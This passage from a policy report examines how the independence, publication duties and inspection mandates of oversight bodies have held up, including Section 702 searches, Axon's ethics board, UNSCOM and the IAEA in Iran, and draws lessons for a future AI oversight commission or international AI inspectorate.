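In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, later that month, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned within days, and Smith paused the project. Axon lost its most independent critics and later set up a different advisory council. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that match faces against a watch list, ending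 the 2019 limit after about six years.

### Advising and blocking

Each grade in the table reflects what happened to the act the board opposed. Where a government moved against the board itself, the grade reflects what happened to the removal of its members.

| Case | What the board could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk phone records, United States | Advise and publish | Exposed and reversed |
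| Dismissals from the privacy board | Advise and publish | Left standing, with an appeal pending |
| Dismissals from the FTC | Make rules, decide cases, sue | Left standing |
| Dismissal of a Federal Reserve governor | Make binding decisions | Attempted and blocked, so far |
| Early end of the Hungarian commissioner's term | Investigate, and order an end to unlawful data processing | Left standing |
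| Taser drones for schools, Axon | Advise and publish | Attempted and blocked |

Advisers succeeded when someone else had a reason to act. Congress faced an expiry date, and Axon faced bad publicity. Before the resignations, the Axon board's vote had not stopped Smith from announcing the drones. Members can resign only once, and the company or government can then choose more compliant advisers. Advice can still do good without publicity, as the face recognition decision did for six years.

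The power to block did not protect the FTC's members. The Federal Reserve has that power too, but it also has an explicit removal clause, a long history and financial markets that would react badly to an attack on it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in Cook's case that uncertainty about the bank's independence would risk destabilising the economy. At least at first, attacking an AI commission would carry no such risk to deter a president.

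The timing of court intervention mattered a great deal. Cook kept her post because a judge blocked her removal before it took effect. Humphrey died while his case was in the courts, and his estate won only his back pay. A member's fixed term keeps running during a lawsuit, so a government that expects to lose the case in three years may still think the removal is worthwhile.

A government can also keep an agency's leaders and remove nearly everyone under them. Russell Vought, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, tried to fire 90% of its staff. One court blocked him, an appeals panel lifted the block, and the full D.C. Circuit heard the dispute in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *CFPB Shutdown Hearing Probes Courts’ Sway Over Trump-Era Firings*, 2026).

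### What an American AI commission could still have

America's current AI testing centre has no legal independence. If Congress replaced it with a five-member commission that could block the release of a dangerous model, the president could still fire the commissioners at will. Under Slaughter, an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and the commission would be doing that when it issued an order to a developer. The Federal Reserve exception probably wouldn't protect the commissioners, because no early American institution resembles an AI regulator.

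The majority left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, and wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. A commission that tested models and reported to Congress might qualify. Its founding law should then state the causes for which members can be removed, which the privacy board's did not. The court quoted an older ruling that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may count as help to Congress, but suing a company that refuses access to its models would be an executive act. The commission might therefore have to rely on voluntary agreements, as the present centre does, or on Congress's own subpoenas.

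Congress could also use procedure to protect a commission that does block releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorum rules and supermajority votes among the remaining options. If at most three of the five commissioners could belong to one party and a block needed four votes, the president's three appointees could not block a critic's model on their own. Firing the other two would not help, because a block would still need four votes. The president would have to replace them with compliant members from outside the party, which normally requires the Senate's consent.

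The same rule would make the commission easy to disable. With two members gone, it could not block anything, including a model that helps people make biological weapons. If the law instead required the commission's approval before any release, the dismissals would stop all releases, and developers would depend on the president to fill the seats. Congress would have to choose between these risks.

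Another option is to let the commission ask for a block and a federal judge decide. The FTC already goes to court for injunctions to hold up mergers. Judges' tenure comes from the Constitution, so Slaughter doesn't affect it. A president could still stop the commission from asking, so this would guard against wrongful blocks but not against favours to a friendly company.

States have more freedom because the ruling concerns only the federal executive. A state could still give its AI regulators fixed terms and real protection from removal if its own constitution allows. But that protection would matter little if the Trump administration succeeded in overriding the state AI laws they enforce.

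## Does publication stop misuse or only record it?

Congress can order an agency to publish what it does even if the president can dismiss everyone who runs it. Publication gives courts, legislators, journalists and companies the facts they need to object, and officials may behave better if they expect scrutiny.

What outsiders can find out depends on what the agency has to publish, as the imaginary Model Safety Office shows.

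| What the office publishes | Misuse this can reveal | Misuse this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, including legal interpretations and test thresholds | A new reading of the law, or a new harm added to the tests | Officials who ignore the rules |
| Individual decisions, with reasons | A weak pretext, or different treatment of two similar models | A decision that officials put off for months |
| Statistics | A jump in data requests, or longer delays | Whom it affected, and why |

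Publishing a statute is not enough to prevent misuse if officials keep their interpretation of it secret. Before 2013, anyone could read Section 215 of the Patriot Act, but not the interpretation that let the government collect most Americans' phone records.

### Searching for Americans

The FBI's searches for Americans in foreign intelligence data are a good test of whether publication stops misuse, because auditors, a court and yearly statistics have all covered them.

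Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, lets the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special surveillance court reviews the general procedures once a year but does not approve individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, reported about 350,000 targets in 2025 in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). If a target emails an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives data on about 3% of the targets and can search it for a name, phone number or email address. The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but the FBI can find an American's messages through these searches without a warrant.

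A search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, though until 2024 agents could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes. Audits found few problems at first, but from about 2016 Justice Department lawyers found more and more improper searches, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025). Many came from "batch jobs", in which an agent searches for a long list of terms with one justification, so a single mistake can produce thousands of violations.

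In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as agents applied them, were inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Agents continued to search the foreign intelligence database improperly, looking up people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department's lawyers attributed many violations to agents misunderstanding the rules. The software also made mistakes easy because it included Section 702 data in every search unless the agent opted out.

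The FBI's count then fell by more than 99% in three years.

| Year to the end of November | FBI search terms for Americans | Main rule changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Software leaves out Section 702 data by default; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy director approves searches on politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers approve every batch; penalties for repeated careless searches |
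| 2024 | 5,518 | New law requires approval of almost every search for an American and bans most searches only for evidence of a crime |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI switches off a filter that left searches unrecorded, then restores it with logging |

The figures count unique search terms, so one person with ten email addresses can be counted ten times, while a term that agents use repeatedly is counted once. One investigation into foreign hackers accounts for most of the jump in 2021, so 2020 is the fairer starting point.

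### Did publication cause the fall?

The steepest part of the fall began before anyone outside government could see the numbers. The 2015 law that made other agencies publish their counts exempted the FBI. The government voluntarily began releasing the FBI's figures in the spring of 2022, with its report on 2021. The FBI had already changed its software's default setting in June and August 2021.

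Officials pressed for those changes through official channels, without publicity. Justice Department lawyers audited the searches and reported violations to the surveillance court. The court warned in November 2020 that the failures were more pervasive than it had believed, and Attorney General Merrick Garland told the FBI in April 2021 to fix any systemic errors. When the FBI reported that over three months it had run no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, the court wrote that this "strains credulity".

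Compliance improved at about the same time. The FBI's internal auditors judged that 82% of a sample of searches from April 2020 to March 2021 met the legal standard, compared with 96% of a smaller sample from July 2021 to March 2022. Both samples included searches of data from other foreign intelligence surveillance. They are still better evidence of compliance than the total number of searches, which could also fall if agents stopped running proper ones.

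Publication probably contributed more to what happened next. In May 2023 the government released the court ruling that described the donor searches, 13 months after the court issued it. Members of Congress cited such abuses when they debated renewing Section 702 the following spring. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The law that passed in April 2024 required a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches for Americans, except in emergencies. The number of these searches fell another 90% that year, but it had already fallen 93% between 2020 and 2023.

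This account rests on timing, because neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has analysed why searches fell. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that their colleagues disliked the paperwork, were tired of audits, and feared what some called "FISA jail", the penalties for improper searches. Some FBI and Justice Department staff were very worried that agents were skipping searches they should run and might miss a threat. If so, part of the fall came from oversight deterring legitimate searches.

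### What the totals leave out

Section 702 statistics cover only the searches that the FBI records as searches. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main system that let agents pick out individuals who had communicated with a target. The lawyers concluded that each use was a new search, but the system had not recorded these searches. They thought most would have met the legal standard, since each one narrowed an earlier search, but nobody could check. The Brennan Center points out that the FBI had not counted searches for Americans made with this tool. The figure of 5,518 for 2024 is therefore too low by an unknown amount.

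FBI Director Kash Patel told a hearing in 2026 that more than 99% of the bureau's searches complied with the rules, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece critical of the programme. That rate can't include searches the FBI never logged.

The trend also depends on the starting year. The count rose by 34% in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, highlights a 94% drop since 2022. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows whether misuse rose or fell. Some of the 2025 increase came from searches for material that prosecutors must preserve or give to defendants, which rose from 113 to 1,081. Those figures include repeated terms, so subtracting them from the total would be wrong, but these searches could explain up to about half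 of the rise.

Searches on politicians, journalists and religious leaders would be more worrying. According to a floor statement in the Congressional Record, the FBI ran more than three times as many of these in 2025 as in 2024, and Congress does not know whom they concerned. The same total could come from investigating threats against candidates or from surveillance of the president's critics. The inspector general also recommended that the FBI record every request to its deputy director for such a search, including those not approved. The FBI declined, saying this would take resources without further protecting privacy. Without those records, nobody can calculate a refusal rate like the one Britain publishes for its judicial commissioners.

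People seldom find out that agents have searched their names. In 2025 the government notified defendants in six criminal proceedings that it meant to use certain foreign intelligence surveillance against them. About thirteen years after his arrest, an earlier defendant, Agron Hasbajrami, obtained a ruling that some searches for his communications had required a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) covers the case.

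### The ruling that stayed secret

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed the Section 702 surveillance programme for another year but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The public learned of this from the New York Times on 9 April (The American Prospect, 2026). The law was about to expire, so members of Congress had a strong reason to want the ruling before they voted.

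Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, used the deadline to get the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee to promise to ask for the ruling's release. They agreed when the Senate passed a 45-day extension at the end of April (Sen. Ron Wyden's office's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*), and they asked for it by 15 May. The administration did not release the ruling, and Wyden (2026) described it in a classified letter that other senators could read only in a secure room.

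The law already required publication. Since 2024 the government has had 180 days to finish reviewing significant rulings for release. In 2025 it released one ruling 178 days after the court issued it and another after 180. The same period for the 2026 ruling would have ended in mid-September, although the legal deadline runs from the start of the review. Homeland Security News Wire reported in October that the ruling was still secret and accused the government of breaking the law. There is no penalty for missing the deadline.

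Section 702 expired in June. On 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up a House bill that would have renewed it until 2029, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The secret ruling was only one of the issues. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that many Democrats withdrew their support after Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist from a housing agency, as temporary head of national intelligence.

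The expiry changed little in practice because the court's existing orders let the agencies continue collecting until 17 March 2027. The new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline. Some senior Democrats want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. More than two dozen advocacy groups are asking Congress to keep it out of any must-pass bill. Their letter cites the searches on protesters and the 19,000 donors (Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*). People seeking a warrant rule can still use the published examples five years after some of these searches.

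The mass searches of donors and protesters count as exposed and reversed on the outcome scale, because auditors found them and the FBI changed its practice. The searches through filtering tools have no grade yet because the ruling that would show whether they stopped is still classified.

### Streetlights and council votes

Some American cities require police to publish their plans for surveillance technology and seek the elected council's approval before using it. San Diego adopted such an ordinance after a case of mission creep. In 2016 the city approved thousands of streetlights with cameras and sensors for studying traffic and parking. Police began using the footage in criminal investigations in 2018, but most residents did not hear about it until the following year. The mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020, and the council passed the ordinance in 2022.

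A year later San Diego's council approved new streetlight cameras for the police, this time with licence-plate readers, although the city's privacy advisory board had voted against them. Publication and the vote gave opponents a chance to make their case, but they lost. The police use of the cameras therefore counts as left standing, with the council's open consent. San Francisco went further in March 2024, when voters loosened a 2019 ordinance to let police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

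New York City's 2020 law requires police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, but does not require a vote. Each policy must describe what the technology does, who may use it and how the police protect the data. An inspector general within the city's Department of Investigation checks compliance. The inspector general's 2022 review found that the police had largely complied. But they had grouped several technologies under one policy, which made each harder to audit, and used much the same general wording across policies. The policies also did not name the outside agencies that could receive the data.

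That last gap matters most for repurposing, since it would hide a transfer to an agency such as the immigration service. An AI oversight body could comply with a similar law by publishing a policy that mentions sharing with "other government agencies as permitted by law". A useful mandate would require the body to name each recipient and report each transfer.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

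American AI policy has moved away from publication. In May 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) discussed a New York Times report that the White House was considering having the NSA and two other security offices oversee reviews of new models. Hatheway objected that a review with no consequences is hardly oversight and that the intelligence agencies would be no more independent than the industry.

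The voluntary scheme that Trump set up in June is based on Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order told a group led by the NSA to write a framework, due in early August, under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. The order did not require the group to disclose how it assesses models, and the White House then said that it would keep the framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Officials had already told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments.

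Keeping tests secret is justified because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. De Mooy accepts that governments should review models with advanced cyber capabilities and that some details should stay classified. But she argues that export controls have for decades separated what companies must know from what officials need to keep secret. The government publishes the encryption key length or chip performance above which a product needs a licence, so a company can work out its obligations, but it does not publish how officials make their assessments.

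Publishing a threshold can also help companies design around it. After the United States restricted exports of fast AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions that fell just below the limits, and the government had to tighten the rules a year later. AI models are harder to measure than chips. A limit on training compute is easy to publish, but developers can stay under it, and later training that needs little compute can add dangerous abilities. De Mooy would therefore use any published number as a first screen and also test what the model can do.

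She also wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. They can do this if review depends on a compute threshold. If it depends on a capability, such as finding software flaws without human help, the government can publish the category, but nobody knows whether a model belongs in it until someone tests the finished model.

Publishing decisions would do more to prevent favouritism. De Mooy proposes a fixed list of outcomes, from unconditional release to restriction under a named law, with written reasons for each. If the review period ran out, the developer could release the model, so officials could not block it by stalling. She reports that about 100 organisations had access to restricted models in August, under unpublished criteria. An excluded company therefore cannot tell whether it failed a security test or annoyed an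 official.

Because the government cannot force companies to take part in its thirty-day review, it might also let them advertise that a model has passed. Customers would not know what the review involved, and an official could let a friendly company make the same claim after a cursory look.

Statistics need less secrecy than the tests. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. But there are few frontier models, so a table showing one restriction in a year could be enough to identify the company. The figures would therefore reveal more than the FBI's totals do, which helps outsiders but strengthens the case for withholding them. Someone independent would also have to check the count. The FBI's undercount was discovered because Justice Department lawyers were watching agents use the system, and the executive order's critics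 have found no equivalent auditor for the NSA's group.

### Who has to be transparent?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mostly requires companies to disclose information. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and summarise their assessment of those risks with each new model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

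The state's own duties are lighter. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, but the public cannot obtain those reports under the state's public records law. The office will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027, but anyone who suspected it of using incident reports to punish a critic would learn very little from that summary.

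Disclosures by developers can still help expose misuse by the state. When Anthropic argued in June that other public models had the same ability as Fable 5, outsiders had no common set of published results to check the claim against. If every large developer published comparable assessments, an order against one model would be easier to recognise as selective. But a hostile official can also use published assessments as a pretext.

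De Mooy discusses two federal proposals that would place duties on different parties. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. The department could then not keep the incident entirely to itself, although the public might hear nothing.

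De Mooy argues that a duty to report is only a suggestion if nothing happens when officials ignore it. She would require the reviewing authority to notify an inspector general or Congress of a missed report, keep a public log of waivers, and let its powers lapse if the failures continued. The Section 702 ruling supports her argument, because the deadline for publishing it carried no penalty and was not enough to get it published. Section 702 also shows how a lapse of powers can be weakened, since surveillance could continue for nine months after the law's expiry date under orders already in force. An AI testing scheme with the same feature could keep holding models back long after its legal authority ended.

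## Have international inspectors been kept to their mandate?

A national legislature that loses faith in its AI testers can cut their budget or let their powers lapse. An international inspectorate answers to its member states, but it also depends on them for intelligence and expertise. It has no spies, so it needs tips from national intelligence agencies to find what a country is hiding. Few people can recognise a disguised weapons programme, and many of those who can have worked on weapons for a government. The states best able to help are often the inspected country's enemies, which also have the most to gain from whatever else the inspectors see.

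### The UN commission in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying their salaries. The United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it, and Israel began passing it intelligence in the mid-1990s.

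Iraq moved documents and equipment ahead of inspections, and from 1996 UNSCOM inspectors secretly recorded the radio traffic of the security units they suspected of doing it. They relied on friendly governments to decode the recordings. At that stage the eavesdropping arguably fell within the mandate, because it targeted the concealment of banned weapons. But the same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were also useful to anyone trying to find or overthrow him.

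Scott Ritter, the American inspector who ran much of this work, resigned in August 1998 and soon disclosed Israel's role. He later said American intelligence had taken over the eavesdropping that year and shared little of what it learned with UNSCOM. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported the eavesdropping. American officials acknowledged helping and defended the operation as support for disarmament.

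That defence did not cover another operation. In March 1999 the Post reported that American technicians working on UNSCOM's remote cameras had hidden antennas in the relay stations that carried the pictures and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. The account came from unnamed officials, and the American government did not publicly confirm it. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied letting anyone use the commission for spying.

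Butler had already withdrawn UNSCOM's inspectors on 16 December 1998, hours before American and British forces began four days of bombing. The targets included security and Republican Guard headquarters, and the military analyst William Arkin argued that the inspectors' work had helped planners choose them. Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

The spying counts as exposed and reversed on the outcome scale, but it ended because the inspectors left, and newspapers exposed most of it only afterwards. Iraq had accused the inspectors of espionage for years, and the accusation was largely right. After they left, Iraq had no UN disarmament inspections for almost four years.

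### Did the redesign work?

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Council set the new rules on staff and supervision, and UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, added the rule on intelligence.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments, which paid them | UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government, recruited from as many countries as possible |
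| Money | Governments' contributions at first, then a share of Iraq's oil revenue | A share of Iraq's oil revenue |
| Intelligence | Exchanges with several national agencies | One-way: agencies could give information and got none back |
| Supervision | Commissioners who met occasionally | Commissioners whom the chairman consulted on policy and on his quarterly reports |

UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the American-led invasion of March 2003. Nobody has shown that a government used them as cover for spying. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, resisted pressure to describe gaps in Iraq's paperwork as proof of hidden weapons, and the American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles.

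The new rules made intelligence agencies less willing to help. The CIA later acknowledged that it had not given UNMOVIC information on 21 of the 105 suspect sites it ranked as high or medium priority. An agency that gets nothing in return has less reason to share, though the CIA may have withheld the information for other reasons, such as protecting its informants.

The redesign probably kept governments from using the inspections to spy, though less than four months of inspections is a short test. It could not stop them from ignoring the inspectors' findings or from spying on the inspectors. In 2004 Australian radio reported that intelligence agencies had tapped Blix's mobile phone in Iraq, but this remains unproven.

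### Iran and the IAEA

The IAEA has inspected Iran's nuclear sites since the 1970s under a safeguards agreement, which requires Iran to declare its nuclear material and let the agency check it. On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-nation board found Iran in "non-compliance". Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks before they ended on 24 June.

Iranian officials make two separate accusations about the IAEA. The first is that allegations at the agency served as a "final pretext" for the war, as foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei put it (Stickings, *UN nuclear chief Grossi denies Iranian blame for war*, 2025). The second is that the agency leaks secrets. Iran says it holds documents in which the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, gave Israel details of research sites and the names of scientists, according to Fair Observer. In November 2026,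 Iran's nuclear chief repeated that Grossi was relaying information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026).

Grossi told Al Jazeera that it was "absolutely absurd" to call an IAEA report a green light for an attack. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that he called the leak claims lies and said the bombed sites were publicly well known. This is a good answer about the sites, but it does not address the scientists' names. Israel could have got those elsewhere, for example from Iran's nuclear archive, which its agents stole in 2018. According to the same article, Israeli officials find the accusation ironic because that raid gave the IAEA much of what it knows about Iran's programme.

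The agency has admitted one lapse. After an inspection at the underground Fordow plant on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took pages of a design questionnaire to Vienna. The pages described part of the plant's interior and should have stayed at the site. The IAEA returned them on 26 May, 18 days before the first attack. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Grossi expressed regret but said the pages held nothing that compromised security. Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors, which the agency considered unjustified. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025), an agency report also cited "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and studied confidential IAEA papers some years earlier.

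| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The board's finding preceded the attack by a day | The dates | Established |
| The finding caused or enabled the attack | The timing | Disputed |
| The IAEA gave Israel secrets | Documents that Iran says it holds | Unproven, and the agency denies it |
| Inspectors removed design pages from Fordow | The agency's own report | Established, without evidence that the pages reached an attacker |
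| Iran obtained confidential IAEA papers | The agency's report of 31 May 2025 | The agency's finding |
| Israel's 2018 raid supplied the agency | Israeli officials | Acknowledged by Israel |

An air campaign of that size takes months to prepare, so a vote the day before cannot have prompted it, but the finding may have made the attack easier to justify. Days earlier Grossi had said only that the agency could not tell whether Iran's activities were peaceful. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that no treaty or IAEA body has defined "non-compliance", so others can misrepresent a finding. In the agency's glossary the term means any violation of a safeguards agreement, but a government arguing for war can make it sound like a bomb programme.

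Iran responded by restricting the inspectors. The agency had withdrawn them all for safety by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In August Iran proposed that the agency request each visit to an undamaged site separately, and that talks about the bombed sites wait until Iran had reported on them. Grossi replied that the safeguards agreement could not be suspended. The two sides reached a compromise in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran said it would suspend the deal when UN sanctions returned later that month, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). In November Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran (IAEA, 2025).

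The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June Grossi signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites*, 2026). By August, however, Iran was demanding an agreed protocol for wartime inspections first (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, Reuters, 2026). The agency's statute requires such a report after a finding of non-compliance, but the board had delayed it to give Iran time (UK government, 2026).

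In the following quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Four Western governments said there was no technical reason to keep the inspectors out. On 29 November Iran said the agency must condemn the attacks before it can inspect the bombed sites. It also claimed that information inspectors gathered could be used in new attacks, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *إيران تتحدى الوكالة الذرية وترفض تفتيش منشآتها النووية* ("Iran defies the atomic agency and refuses inspection of its nuclear facilities").

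The alleged leaks have no grade on the outcome scale because nobody has shown that they happened, but the suspicion has done harm. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of roughly a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it has not been able to check Iran's stock for a year and a half. Iran may be using the accusation to hide something. It also has reason to fear telling anyone where the uranium is while two states are willing to bomb it, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives.

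### Confidentiality and managed access

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires it to request only the minimum information it needs, and to share what it learns only with staff who need it and, within limits, with its board. A state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design papers on its own premises. The Fordow pages were supposed to stay at the site, but a few sheets are easy to carry out by mistake.

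States may also refuse individual inspectors. They can use this right to exclude suspected spies, but also the most capable inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced enrichment inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules on access. Any member can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The host can't refuse, but it can limit what the inspectors see under a system called managed access:

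- It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers.
- It may restrict sample analysis to whether relevant chemicals are present.
- It may let inspectors pick a number of rooms at random and enter only those.

An inspected state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. OPCW inspectors can set their chemical analyser to report only substances in its library of relevant chemicals. This is a simpler version of the information barriers that physicists designed for inspecting warheads.

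The Convention also guards against abusive inspection requests. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Blocking a request takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, so nobody knows how well this safeguard or the access rules would work in a real dispute.

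Confidentiality rules for an inspectorate's staff do not stop outsiders from spying on it. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

### The OPCW's power to name attackers

The OPCW's investigators in Syria originally reported whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who. From 2016 a joint team with the UN named culprits, including the Syrian government, until Russia vetoed the team's renewal in late 2017. Britain then called a special session of the OPCW's members, who voted 82 to 24 on 27 June 2018 to have the organisation's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The vote exceeded the two-thirds majority that the rules required.

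Russia called this mission creep. It argued that the members had turned a technical body into a prosecutor and taken over a task that belongs to the Security Council. It also said that a new power needed a formal amendment, which Russia could have blocked because a single negative vote is enough to stop one. Supporters avoided its veto by treating the change as an ordinary decision.

The case for the vote is that the Convention lets members decide any question within its scope and already required investigators to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons used. A ban on chemical weapons is also hard to enforce if nobody may say who broke it. The record gives little support to the charge of bias, because the team has blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks and Islamic State for one in 2015.

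The mandate did grow, so "mission creep" fits in the literal sense. But the members widened it openly, by the required majority, to pursue the treaty's own aim, which is very different from UNSCOM's use of hidden antennas. The new power is still in place, so the case is graded "left standing", which means only that the old boundary moved.

The OPCW's dismissal of its director-general, José Bustani, in 2002 is harder to defend. At American urging, members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to remove him partway through his second term. The United States accused him of mismanagement. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have put OPCW inspectors there while the United States was building its case against Saddam Hussein. An international tribunal for staff disputes ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but, like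 Hungary's data protection commissioner, he did not get his job back.

### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, one of which would enforce standards or restrictions. The most detailed plans for checking compliance with such restrictions copy the confidentiality rules of arms control and in some ways go further. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to large-scale computing and have protected devices analyse sensitive data so that inspectors need not see it.

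The network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose could be misused as UNSCOM's cameras were, since they would be monitoring equipment inside a rival's most sensitive buildings. Baker and colleagues recommend extensive vetting and tight limits on what the devices can do. Aarne and Petrie want someone other than the manufacturer to test every guarantee processor, and a random sample of finished devices to be examined much more closely. Either precaution would have made it riskier to hide antennas in UNSCOM's monitoring system.

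Random sampling also reduces inspectors' need for intelligence. In Aarne and Petrie's example, inspectors who examine one device in a thousand have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be about 10%. Nobody can steer a random sample by offering tips, but the sample covers only devices that the inspectorate knows about. To find hidden chips and secret data centres, both plans rely partly on national intelligence agencies.

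In Aarne and Petrie's plan, the agencies would look for violations and probably report them to the international body, much as they do for nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues note that third parties would struggle to verify the agencies' claims. The guardrails in their summary cover devices, scope and enforcement, but include no rule like Blix's to stop agencies from getting information back.

Staffing raises a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that representatives of member states could staff or monitor the international body, perhaps with one person from each major bloc at every chip factory. They propose checking the factories' own staff for ties to intelligence agencies, but not these representatives. Representatives chosen and paid by their governments would be in much the same position as UNSCOM's borrowed experts. Rival blocs would watch each other, which UNSCOM's arrangement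 did much less to ensure, but this would not protect a smaller country that both blocs wanted to spy on. Recruiting inspectors as widely as UNMOVIC did would be difficult because the people who understand frontier training mostly work for a few companies in the United States and China.

An attacker could also use a register of chips and data centres to choose targets. The largest data centres are hard to hide, as Iran's main enrichment plants were by 2025, but a register could reveal smaller sites and how much computing power each site holds. Iran's claim that inspection data could guide bombers is unproven, but any government that expected an attack on its data centres would have the same worry. Baker and colleagues note that if a government refused inspection, others could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption looks less safe after Iran's case, because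 a country may also refuse inspection for fear of attack.

*International AI Institutions* lists two open questions about changing the mandate: whether members should decide by consensus or by majority, and what rules should govern updates to the institution's mission. If a single state could block any change, the inspectorate might be unable to cover new methods of training AI. If two-thirds of members could widen the mandate, as at the OPCW, they could add tasks that an inspected state did not accept when it joined, and leaving would be that state's surest protection.

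## What would an AI oversight body built on this record look like, and what would it give up?

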